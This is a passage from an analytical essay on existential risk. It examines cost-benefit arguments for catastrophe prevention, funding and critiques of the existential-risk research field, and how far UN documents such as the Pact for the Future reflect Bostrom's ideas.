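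The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which is good value if it lowers the annual chance by as little as 1 in 500,000. Yet Mises Daily, a hostile critic, reports that Posner valued the extinction of the human race at only $600 trillion. Taken at face value, these figures put a lower dollar value on the death of everyone on Earth than on the death of 100 million Americans. This is partly because, as The Harvard Crimson explains, the method gives much lower values in poor countries, where workers have less to spend on their own safety.

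The expected cost in Posner's analysis also depends heavily on the probability. His highest estimate of the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would destroy the world was 1 in 500,000 over ten years, according to The Harvard Crimson, while a group of European and Israeli scientists put it at 1 in 500 million. At $600 trillion, the expected cost of running the collider is $1.2 billion on the first estimate and $1.2 million on the second.

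### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake for a government to prevent every one of several catastrophes, even if preventing each one alone would be worth the cost. This is because paying to avert one disaster leaves people with less money to give up for the next.

In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless people avert them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Considered separately, averting each is worth up to 40% of consumption, so both projects pass a cost-benefit test. But averting both is worth only 60% in total, because the second sacrifice hurts people whom the first has already made poorer. On their measure of welfare, doing nothing scores −5, averting both scores −4.73 and averting just one scores −4.62, so the best choice is to avert only one.

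They then apply rough numbers to seven real dangers, expressing the cost of averting each as a permanent tax on consumption. The last two columns differ in the assumed level of risk aversion, which determines how much worse a severe loss is than a mild one.

| Catastrophe | Expected number per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Worth, at lower risk aversion | Avert it? (lower) | Avert it? (higher) |
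|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | yes | yes |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | no | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | yes | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | yes | no |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | yes | yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | yes | no |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | no | no |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet the best policy leaves out two of them at the lower level of risk aversion and three at the higher. Martin and Pindyck regard risk aversion and the discount rate as choices for policymakers, so economics alone cannot determine which projects to undertake. They stress that the inputs for terrorism and pandemics are speculative. Where a catastrophe would kill people, they convert deaths into lost consumption using the value of a statistical life, and treat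 a given chance of death as at least five times as bad as losing the same fraction of consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), a later paper about lost lives, they find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spend a large share of national income on several dangers at once. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs $40 billion a year, or about 0.14% of American GDP.

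### Jones on AI

The economist Charles Jones does support spending on that scale in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year if it reduced the risk enough.

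In the baseline case of his model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With no weight given to future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million runs with varied inputs, the best amount averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

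The spending recommended in the March 2025 draft looks too high given the draft's own inputs. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which achieve the most, each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The equations seem to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. If so, the right amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Jones does not claim much precision, and according to Gilson (2026), he says he can't give the exact figure.

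On Jones's baseline curve, cutting the risk by the first 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States about a third of a year's GDP, or $9 trillion, for a benefit of $3.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect to get the same cut, over a wider set of dangers, for $400 billion. Both analyses put a similar value on a life, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much safety a dollar buys, which nobody has measured.

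Counting only present people can also favour taking risks. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what chance of killing everyone is worth accepting for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. In a standard model where people are not very risk-averse, the answer is 33%. With more risk aversion it falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even quite risk-averse people should accept a 25% risk. To someone who counts only her own remaining years, dying of cancer and dying in an AI disaster are equally bad. A longtermist would strongly object to this gamble because an AI disaster, unlike cancer, would end humanity.

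### How much safety ordinary appraisal would buy

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless claim that if a government funded every catastrophe-preventing measure that passed a cost-benefit test, it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist government would. They give two reasons.

First, both governments would start with the same things. AI safety, safer laboratories and early detection of pathogens are cheap ways to save living people, and they are also high priorities for longtermists. The main exception is nuclear war. Ord thinks it has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so it ranks higher under ordinary appraisal than under longtermism.

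The second reason is that returns diminish. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. An observatory that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the government then halves the chance of an outbreak by paying the world's biologists to do safer research, the total risk falls by only another 0.25 points.

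Both reasons are plausible, but Shulman and Thornley illustrate the overlap with a graph whose positions they call provisional, and they do not estimate the size of the remaining gap. Whether "almost as much" is accurate also depends on the value of closing that gap. On Bostrom's Earth-only figure, a gap of just 0.01 percentage points is worth a trillion lives. Anyone who accepts that figure will not think the gap is small, so the claim can reassure only more moderate longtermists.

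Refuges are the clearest case where the two policies differ. A well-stocked shelter might let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, which matters enormously to a longtermist, but it would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley propose to fund refuges through *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice used this idea when it assessed rules on access to buildings, noting that the rules would be justified even if people who did not use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each for others' access. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

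Longtermists could raise that amount by persuading people. Shulman and Thornley find the survey by Schubert and colleagues encouraging, but the training that Coleman and colleagues tried did not lead people to give extinction higher priority. Whether or not persuasion works, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pressing governments for more than citizens are willing to pay for. They hope this will reassure people who fear that longtermists with political power would sacrifice the present, a fear that critics of the field's democratic standing also raise.

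### Ord's reply

In comments on a draft of the chapter, Toby Ord was enthusiastic about the cost-benefit work but denied that longtermism has to demand too much. He argued that many moral views, including the idea of a partnership between generations, imply that it is especially bad for a generation to end humanity, and he saw no good reason for them all to require extreme sacrifice. Someone can also think that people matter equally whenever they live and still believe there are limits to what a state may force on its citizens. In *The Precipice*, Ord had suggested raising spending on reducing existential risk at least a hundredfold, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target.

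Thornley answered that the charge was aimed at the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up a vast number of future lives. He accepted that other longtermist arguments need not overshoot, but said officials cannot use them to decide how much a measure must reduce risk for each billion dollars it costs. This is a fair point about budgets, since a duty to one's ancestors does not imply a particular level of spending, and Ord's 1% is a sensible target rather than a calculated figure.

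Ord also doubted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify much government spending. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its official value of a life is about a fifth as high. The same package would therefore bring Britain about one twenty-fifth of the benefits, or roughly $26 billion, for a cost of $400 billion. Even in the United States, where the package's average benefit-cost ratio is 1.6, some measures could fail individually. The AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, whereas the observatory would need to cut it by about 0.019. Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should examine each part separately, but thought it plausible that every proposed measure would pass on less cautious assumptions. Countries too small to pay alone could share the cost, though Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously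 hard to reach.

He also doubted how persuasive cost-benefit calculations are. They have some influence on civil servants making routine choices, but he thought they have little on voters or elected politicians, and that they bore or even repel many people. In Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner had blamed inaction partly on a related problem, an "imagination cost". These dangers seem too weird for most people to take seriously, and a table of discounted benefits seems unlikely to change that.

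Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a test for which measures governments should fund, and that campaigners could use whatever arguments worked, including longtermist ones, to get those measures funded. Ord said this brought their views fairly close together. He still thought that politicians may lead public opinion on moral grounds, as they did in ending slavery, and that a small policy is not undemocratic just because it fails a cost-benefit test. Thornley accepted the point about small policies. Both rejected the extreme case of a government halving everyone's income to reduce existential risk by one in a million.

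## How scholars, funders and officials received the argument

In 2013 Bostrom complained that scholars were neglecting existential risk. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, he had searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in 2012 and found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. He blamed this partly on the subject, which belongs to no single discipline and does not suit ordinary research methods. He also worried that any new money would go mostly to smaller dangers that established disciplines already knew how to study.

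### A small field

To measure how much had changed, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, in July 2024 for *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). They found 3,437 documents containing the phrases "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They used software to group documents that cited many of the same works, then read titles and abstracts to identify each group's topic. They discarded groups that used "existential risk" in another sense, for instance about a patient's illness, and kept ten groups containing 1,105 documents.

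They counted about 10 documents for 2010 and more than 150 for 2023. Some of these mention the subject only in passing, and the figures are not comparable with Bostrom's, because he searched a different database for a different phrase. The count also doesn't measure agreement. It includes papers that argue fears about AI are overstated, and in most of the papers on pandemics, "existential risk" just means a grave danger.

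Bostrom's own papers still dominate the field's vocabulary. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, found that his 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework. (The older papers had also had longer to collect them.)

His worry about where the money would go has only partly come true. Climate change is now the second-largest topic, and a group of papers on feeding people after a global disaster has emerged since 2015. But the largest topic is AI, which he considered one of the most important. Nuclear war doesn't form a group of its own.

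The research comes from a narrow set of people. Authors in the United States and Britain produce about 60% of it. Judging by first names, about 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of those ten work at a few specialist organisations.

### Institutions and money

One of those organisations was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. According to the closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

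Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*. According to The Decoder, he also admits in his final report that the institute might have needed to put more effort into university politics. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The dispute he describes is administrative, so the closure is little evidence of whether Oxford's philosophers accepted Bostrom's argument.

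The technology investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which remains one of the field's main institutions. Much of the field's money also comes from technology fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna set up the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 it had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk. Not all of the AI money concerned existential risk.

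Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became another large donor to the field in early 2022, when he launched a fund for longtermist projects. The exchange went bankrupt that November, the fund collapsed with it, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The loss of the fund left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and the scandal embarrassed a movement whose ideas Bankman-Fried had publicly championed.

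Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. Its spending on technical AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

That is still less than a sixth of the total. Coefficient Giving also funds work on farm animals and housing, and it has set aside $175 million in 2026 to help people alive now through projects that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. A donor who believed that the tiniest cut in existential risk outweighs saving a billion lives would have no reason to fund any of these. So the field's main funder treats existential risk as one of several priorities and has not adopted Bostrom's ranking.

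Small grants can have a large effect if they train people. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first class had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, some at government institutes.

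### A critique from inside the field

When they published *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp was at the Cambridge centre. They think the study of global catastrophes is vital, but they object to the "techno-utopian approach", their term for a combination of total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. They find this approach in Bostrom's papers and, in a milder form, in Ord's *The Precipice*.

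Cremer and Kemp first object that definitions of existential risk hide moral choices. Bostrom at least made his values explicit by tying existential catastrophe to technological maturity. Later definitions refer to the loss of humanity's "potential" or of "expected value". These terms sound neutral, but identifying a threat to our potential requires first deciding what that potential is. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that the route to safety already involves such choices. Whether slowing down AI looks dangerous or prudent, for example, depends on whether one thinks our potential lies in advanced technology.

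They therefore want researchers to study the causes of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. This would work well for extinction, because people with very different values can agree on whether it has happened. The separation would be harder to maintain in budget decisions, because a government choosing between a refuge for a few thousand survivors and a new hospital has to decide how much the distant future matters.

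Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's moral views are unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of the consequentialists. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to let a small group with one outlook decide which dangers everyone else should face, though they accept that an unpopular view can be correct.

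The later figures from Jehn and colleagues, who include Kemp, support the charge on nationality and gender but do not cover the researchers' beliefs. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that many people share the aim of preventing extinction, though few think it should come first.

Cremer and Kemp propose recruiting people with more varied values and putting the field's policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones, and expect voters to oppose risks that could kill them. That seems right for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it doesn't help much with the interests of people not yet born. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that safety from existential risk benefits all later generations, so even a world government acting for everyone alive would receive only a small part of the benefit. A well-informed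 assembly might therefore still spend less on prevention than a longtermist would want.

### Could the argument excuse atrocities?

Cremer and Kemp report that Peter Singer and the philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* with Beard, have both warned that someone who sees the world in terms of existential risk could justify almost anything that seemed to improve humanity's chance of surviving to expand beyond the Earth. *Endgame Philosophy* draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt to argue that genocidal thinking begins with attempts to remove such dangers once and for all and to make people predictable and controllable.

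Taken alone, Bostrom's arithmetic does imply this. On his Earth-only figure, cutting existential risk by 0.00002 percentage points is worth two billion lives, so it would justify killing one billion people if there were no other way to achieve the cut.

Defenders can answer that mass killing would be far more likely to raise existential risk than to reduce it, because it would start wars and destroy trust. This is a good reply in nearly every real case, but it depends on the facts, and people who commit atrocities tend to believe that their situation is exceptional. A more reliable defence is to accept moral constraints, as Greaves and MacAskill do, so that some acts are wrong whatever their expected value.

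Cremer and Kemp warn that the argument could be used to justify atrocities, as Stalin used Marx, though they do not accuse most believers of wanting this. They expect the danger to come mainly from governments, which often use emergencies to gain power. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

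None of these governments needed to count future lives. The examples are good evidence that fear of catastrophe can damage democracies, but they don't show that Bostrom's argument makes the damage worse. Bostrom himself warned in 2013 that governments could exploit alarm about speculative risks. In a footnote, he suggested keeping total public worry roughly constant but shifting more of it to existential risks, so that people would worry less about a terrorist attack that might kill a few thousand. Even if that were possible, it would not limit what governments could use public worry to justify.

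### Surveillance and vulnerable technologies

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the hardest case for his defenders. It considers inventions that would destroy civilisation by default. One example is "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. Others are a weapon that lets a country safely strike first, an experiment that goes disastrously wrong, and a technology that does a little harm with each use until the total is catastrophic.

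For some of these dangers, Bostrom's solution combines strong global governance with preventive policing. As Cremer and Kemp describe it, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials, watched by AI to prevent abuse, could send drones or police to stop anyone who seemed to be making a weapon. The paper's policy advice adds that in some scenarios this system would have to exist before the technology was invented.

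Cremer and Kemp reject the sympathetic reading of this as a thought experiment about a world we may not live in. They say Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a talk with over 2.5 million views. It also fits some of his earlier writing. In 2002 he argued that if a country went ahead with technology that could cause extinction, others should treat the decision as an act of aggression and might have to strike first. In 2013 he wrote that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual.

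Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or delay dangerous technologies. They point to a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on the subject. But weather modification was a government project that other governments could watch. Their proposal does not fully answer Bostrom's hypothetical, in which one person could build a devastating weapon at home. A ban would then be hard to enforce without the kind of monitoring that Cremer and Kemp want to avoid.

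Their objections are much stronger on the question of what governments should do now. They find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they note that the states and companies most likely to create dangerous technologies often control the surveillance too. A system that had to be ready before a dangerous technology was invented would also be certain to reduce freedom, while the danger was still unconfirmed. Even under maxipok, such a system is justified only if it prevents more risk than it creates, because it could lead to permanent tyranny, a risk Bostrom raised in 2013.

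### What sixteen policy people said

Critics and defenders both assume that the argument could influence officials. In interviews between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams asked 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy how they saw catastrophic risks (*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, 2021). Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest came from civil society groups and companies.

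Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted, who led them to others. This gave them access to very senior people, but it may also have favoured people who already took the subject seriously. Each interview lasted between 30 and 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them and what stood in the way. The researchers then looked for patterns in the transcripts and identified four themes:

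- *Scepticism*: interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. Several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. One adviser predicted this about pandemics in late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 spread.
- *Realism*: they blamed rivalry between states, unstable budgets and a lack of time. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". Some distrusted grand new systems and preferred to build on what already existed.
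- *Influence*: they thought individuals could make a difference, especially by shaping how people talked about a new issue before political positions hardened.
- *Governance outside government*: many put more hope in scientists, companies, funders and professional standards than in states.

The obstacles they described were mostly practical. When lawmakers have no time and health agencies struggle to get steady funding, a better argument about the value of the future may not change much.

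Interviewees disagreed about whether to use the language of global catastrophe. One said it scared senior leaders, who would think it "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", a phrase closer to what officials already knew. Another, who had moved from government to an advocacy organisation, hoped that within three to five years people could mention existential risk to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". The vocabulary did become more respectable, and in 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

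Two of the stories show how ideas can reach policy. One interviewee had read theoretical work on artificial general intelligence and later warned decision-makers about its dangers. Another persuaded a senior aide in Congress that part of the subject deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the issue, although the interviewee said the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about it.

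Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their 16 interviews represent policymakers in general. They also did not ask whether the interviewees accepted the argument from future generations, so the study is more informative about how officials react to the idea of catastrophic risk than about what they thought of Bostrom's reasoning.

### Have advocates changed their argument?

Some advocates now make their case to governments without astronomical numbers, as Shulman and Thornley did in their 2023 cost-benefit analysis. Coefficient Giving cites the speed of AI progress as its reason for urgency. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he used to doubt whether his colleagues' work on AI risk was as important or tractable as they thought. He had repeatedly half-expected AI progress to slow down, but it had not.

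This differs in tone from the "most important century" essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the same organisation. Cremer and Kemp thought those essays strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach. The difference may reflect each man's emphasis rather than a change in the organisation's views, as Berger had spent most of his career there on global health.

Philosophers still use the argument's large numbers. In 2026, MacAskill and Assadi reasoned about 10²² star systems even as they criticised maxipok. Ord still favoured moral appeals over cost-benefit tables in his exchange with Thornley.

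The near-term case is not new either. Posner was estimating the monetary cost of catastrophes in 2004. Jehn and colleagues describe a 2015 paper by Seth Baum, one of the field's two most prolific authors. The paper concluded that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophe, and that only some depend on the far future. Advocates had both arguments well before FTX collapsed.

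Advocates of existential risk reduction may now have more reason to use the near-term argument. FTX's bankruptcy made longtermism harder to promote, and AI began to improve very quickly at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

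## How influence on policy is judged, and the United Nations record

A government that acts on a catastrophic risk may have accepted the argument about the distant future or the one about people alive today, or it may have acted for other reasons. To judge Bostrom's influence, we need to know how far officials have adopted the idea of existential risk, and why.

### Five kinds of evidence

Uptake means official use of the idea, and there are five kinds of evidence for it:

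- *Wording*: an official text uses the field's terms. In the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), for example, Secretary-General António Guterres wanted to help governments "enhance long-termism".
- *Analysis*: officials study or rank catastrophic risks, as many governments do in national risk registers.
- *Legal duty*: a law or treaty requires someone to act. Guterres noted that many countries had already written duties to future generations into their constitutions or laws.
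- *Institution*: someone has the job of dealing with the subject. Some countries have commissioners who advise on how today's decisions will affect people in the future.
- *Money*: a budget pays for the work, as NASA's did when it tested a way of deflecting an asteroid.

Wording is usually the easiest of the five kinds for a government to provide. A president can sign a declaration that mentions extinction without spending money or giving up power, so wording alone is weak evidence that a government takes the risk seriously. But the five kinds don't come in a fixed order. Money can come before wording, as it did with NASA's asteroid tracking, which began before Bostrom's first paper on existential risk.

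### What caused it?

The asteroid programme shows why we also need a separate test of cause. Three questions help:

1. Does the text cite future generations, or humanity's lost potential, as a reason to act?
2. Did known advocates of reducing existential risk help to draft it?
3. Would ordinary concerns about security, health or the environment explain it just as well?

Diplomats can talk about future generations without drawing on Bostrom's work. The founders of the United Nations promised in 1945 to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development (the Brundtland Commission) complained that people then alive were "rapidly closing the options for future generations". A text that gave the loss of all later lives as its reason for preventing extinction would be much better evidence of Bostrom's influence than one that only mentioned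 future generations.

Evidence about who wrote a text is stronger, but it mainly explains the wording. An advocate who helps with a draft may leave out her own reasons and use the ones she thinks officials will accept. There may also be no sign that she was involved.

The third question is the hardest because we can't observe what would have happened without Bostrom. If a pandemic or a war would probably have led to the same text anyway, we can say at most that his argument might have helped.

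### The UN archive before 2021

In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) examined how documents in the UN Digital Library discussed existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they counted, 67 (69%) were about nuclear war, and the other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to threats such as AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, and wanted it to address these as it already addressed nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

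A low count of mentions does not prove neglect, because an organization can work on a danger without calling it an existential risk. The World Health Organization has done so with pandemics for decades.

The count is more useful as a baseline. Fear that nuclear war could end humanity is much older than Bostrom's work, so the 67 mentions of it are not evidence of his influence. But his 2002 paper contributed the general category, which puts nuclear war, plagues and AI under one heading, and that category was nearly absent from the archive. If UN officials began to use it soon afterwards, we would need to explain why.

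### *Our Common Agenda*

In 2020, for the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*. He wrote that new technologies, climate change and diseases that spread from animals to people had made "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" more likely on several fronts. He called for an effort to define and identify these risks better, but did not want governments to wait for agreed definitions before acting.

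He proposed several things that would make this practical:

- a report on global risks every five years
- an Emergency Platform, which would automatically bring together governments, companies and experts in any large enough crisis
- a Futures Lab to improve forecasting and long-term planning
- a Declaration on Future Generations
- a Special Envoy for Future Generations to represent people not yet born

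None of this obliged a government to do anything. A Secretary-General can recommend, but member states decide.

The UN report's vocabulary probably came, directly or indirectly, from the field of existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) had recommended building international attention and support for reducing existential risk, so Bostrom's institute wanted texts like this one. Yet finm and ab (2021), summarising the report for other effective altruists in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, called the UN's interest "unexpectedly strong". Their surprise is mild evidence against an organised campaign, though people they did not know about may have helped.

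Guterres's reasons are less like Bostrom's. He argued that failing to prepare for serious risks loses far more lives and money than preparing for them. This is close to the cost-benefit case for protecting people alive today. He also appealed to human dignity and to the precautionary principle, the rule that we should guard against serious harm before science has confirmed it. He was writing during the Covid-19 pandemic and drew many of his lessons from it.

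He did count the 10.9 billion people expected to be born this century, but that is only about a millionth of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's Earth-only calculation. The envoy would represent people born over the coming century, many of whom will be the children and grandchildren of people now alive. An official can care a great deal about them without having a view on whether humanity should last a billion years.

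Guterres said his proposal for an envoy built on one that his predecessor had made in 2013. United Nations University, the UN's own research body, traces a similar idea back to the Brundtland Commission's report, published 15 years before Bostrom's first paper on existential risk. Bostrom's argument may explain some of the wording in Guterres's report, but it isn't needed to explain the main proposals for future generations.

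### A hazard report by the field's own researchers

The call for better definitions gave specialists in existential risk an opportunity. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), who presented it partly as a response to Guterres. Two of the seven authors worked at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Switzerland and two at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The others came from the UN office itself, the International Science Council and University College London. The Simon Institute also paid for the literature review and the survey.

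They defined an existential risk as an event that could cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". A global catastrophic risk could kill at least 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people) or alter humanity's future course, but humanity could recover. Both definitions resemble Bostrom's, but the first omits an important case that his includes, in which a peaceful society stops developing for ever without collapsing.

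The UN office and the International Science Council had catalogued 302 hazards, from hailstorms to computer failures. Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 responses. They ranked each hazard by the share of its respondents who said yes. All 26 respondents for international armed conflict said it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no.

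The ten hazards with the most agreement included nuclear weapons, deadly pandemics, large volcanic eruptions and war, but also harmful algal blooms and insecure internet-connected devices. The method probably explains this odd mix. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, and the score measures agreement that something *could* escalate, not how likely it is to escalate or how many people would die. Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue had no entry for climate change or AI. Stauffer and colleagues added both as forces that could create or worsen other hazards, and described AI as "an existential risk in and of itself".

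The note is good evidence of influence on wording and analysis. It recommends, for example, that governments plan for the hazards most able to escalate as well as the most frequent ones, but it creates no duty, office or budget. It estimates the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century, and reports that no global fund exists specifically to prepare for extreme volcanic risks.

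People from the field wrote most of the note and paid for much of the research, making it the clearest case of direct authorship in the UN record. Even so, they argued largely from near-term risks and did not rest their case on a vast future. They criticised the idea that global catastrophic risks are all far off, citing more than 75 years of nuclear danger, and focused on how a hazard gets out of control rather than on the end states that interest philosophers.

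### The Pact and the Declaration

World leaders met in New York in September 2024 for the Summit of the Future, which Guterres had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. In the draft *Pact for the Future* (2024) sent to the General Assembly, they declared that they were "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote on 22 September, according to the United Nations record of the resolution.

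This is a high point in wording, because the category that Boyd and Wilson could hardly find in the archive now appeared in the second paragraph of a text that governments had negotiated. But a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not legally bind states, and the sentence describes a danger but contains no instruction to reduce it. The published version, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), lists as its first action achieving the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and the environment.

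In a paper written the year before the summit, the Government of Canada (2023) said existential risks would be on the agenda because of the fame of the field's founders, endorsements from technology billionaires, the support of effective altruists and the prominence of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. It also reported growing scepticism about the idea's philosophical foundations and some supporters' motives, so the paper was not simply promoting the field. This is the most direct official statement cited here that the field influenced the UN, but it is a judgement and doesn't show who persuaded whom. Governments also had other reasons to mention catastrophe, since they had recently lived through a pandemic and a nuclear power was fighting a war in Ukraine.

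The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), an annex to the Pact, does not contain the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction". Yet it is where one would most expect to find Bostrom's argument, because it covers everyone who does not yet exist, without stopping at the coming century. The governments define future generations as those who "will inherit this planet", which assumes that such people will exist. Their concern is what kind of world those people will inherit, which fits the older tradition of sustainable development but leaves out the possibility that there will be no future generations.

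The governments also said that the "most effective way" to protect future generations is to invest in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law. Their 13 pledges cover migration, gender equality, schooling and the return of cultural property. Someone who accepted Bostrom's ranking might welcome many of these, but would not put them first. The closest the governments come to catastrophic risk is a promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges".

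The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) reports that negotiators contested every sentence for months, so what they left out may reflect bargaining rather than a philosophy. But any delegations that wanted the stronger argument in the text did not get it.

The verbs in the last paragraph tell us how much the governments committed themselves to:

- They "take note" of the proposal for a Special Envoy. In UN usage this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval.
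- They "decide" to hold a high-level meeting to review the Declaration during the Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in 2028.
- They "request" a report from the Secretary-General for that meeting.

So the firm commitments are a meeting and a report. The UN itself is responsible for both, and neither requires a government to change a policy.

### A survey of 28 risks

Guterres's proposed risk report became the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024). The report narrowed more than 100 risks from over 40 earlier reports to 28. It surveyed people in governments, companies, charities, universities and the UN between February and May 2024, and kept 1,111 responses from 136 countries. Only 83 came from representatives of member states, and 46% of all respondents were in Europe or Northern America.

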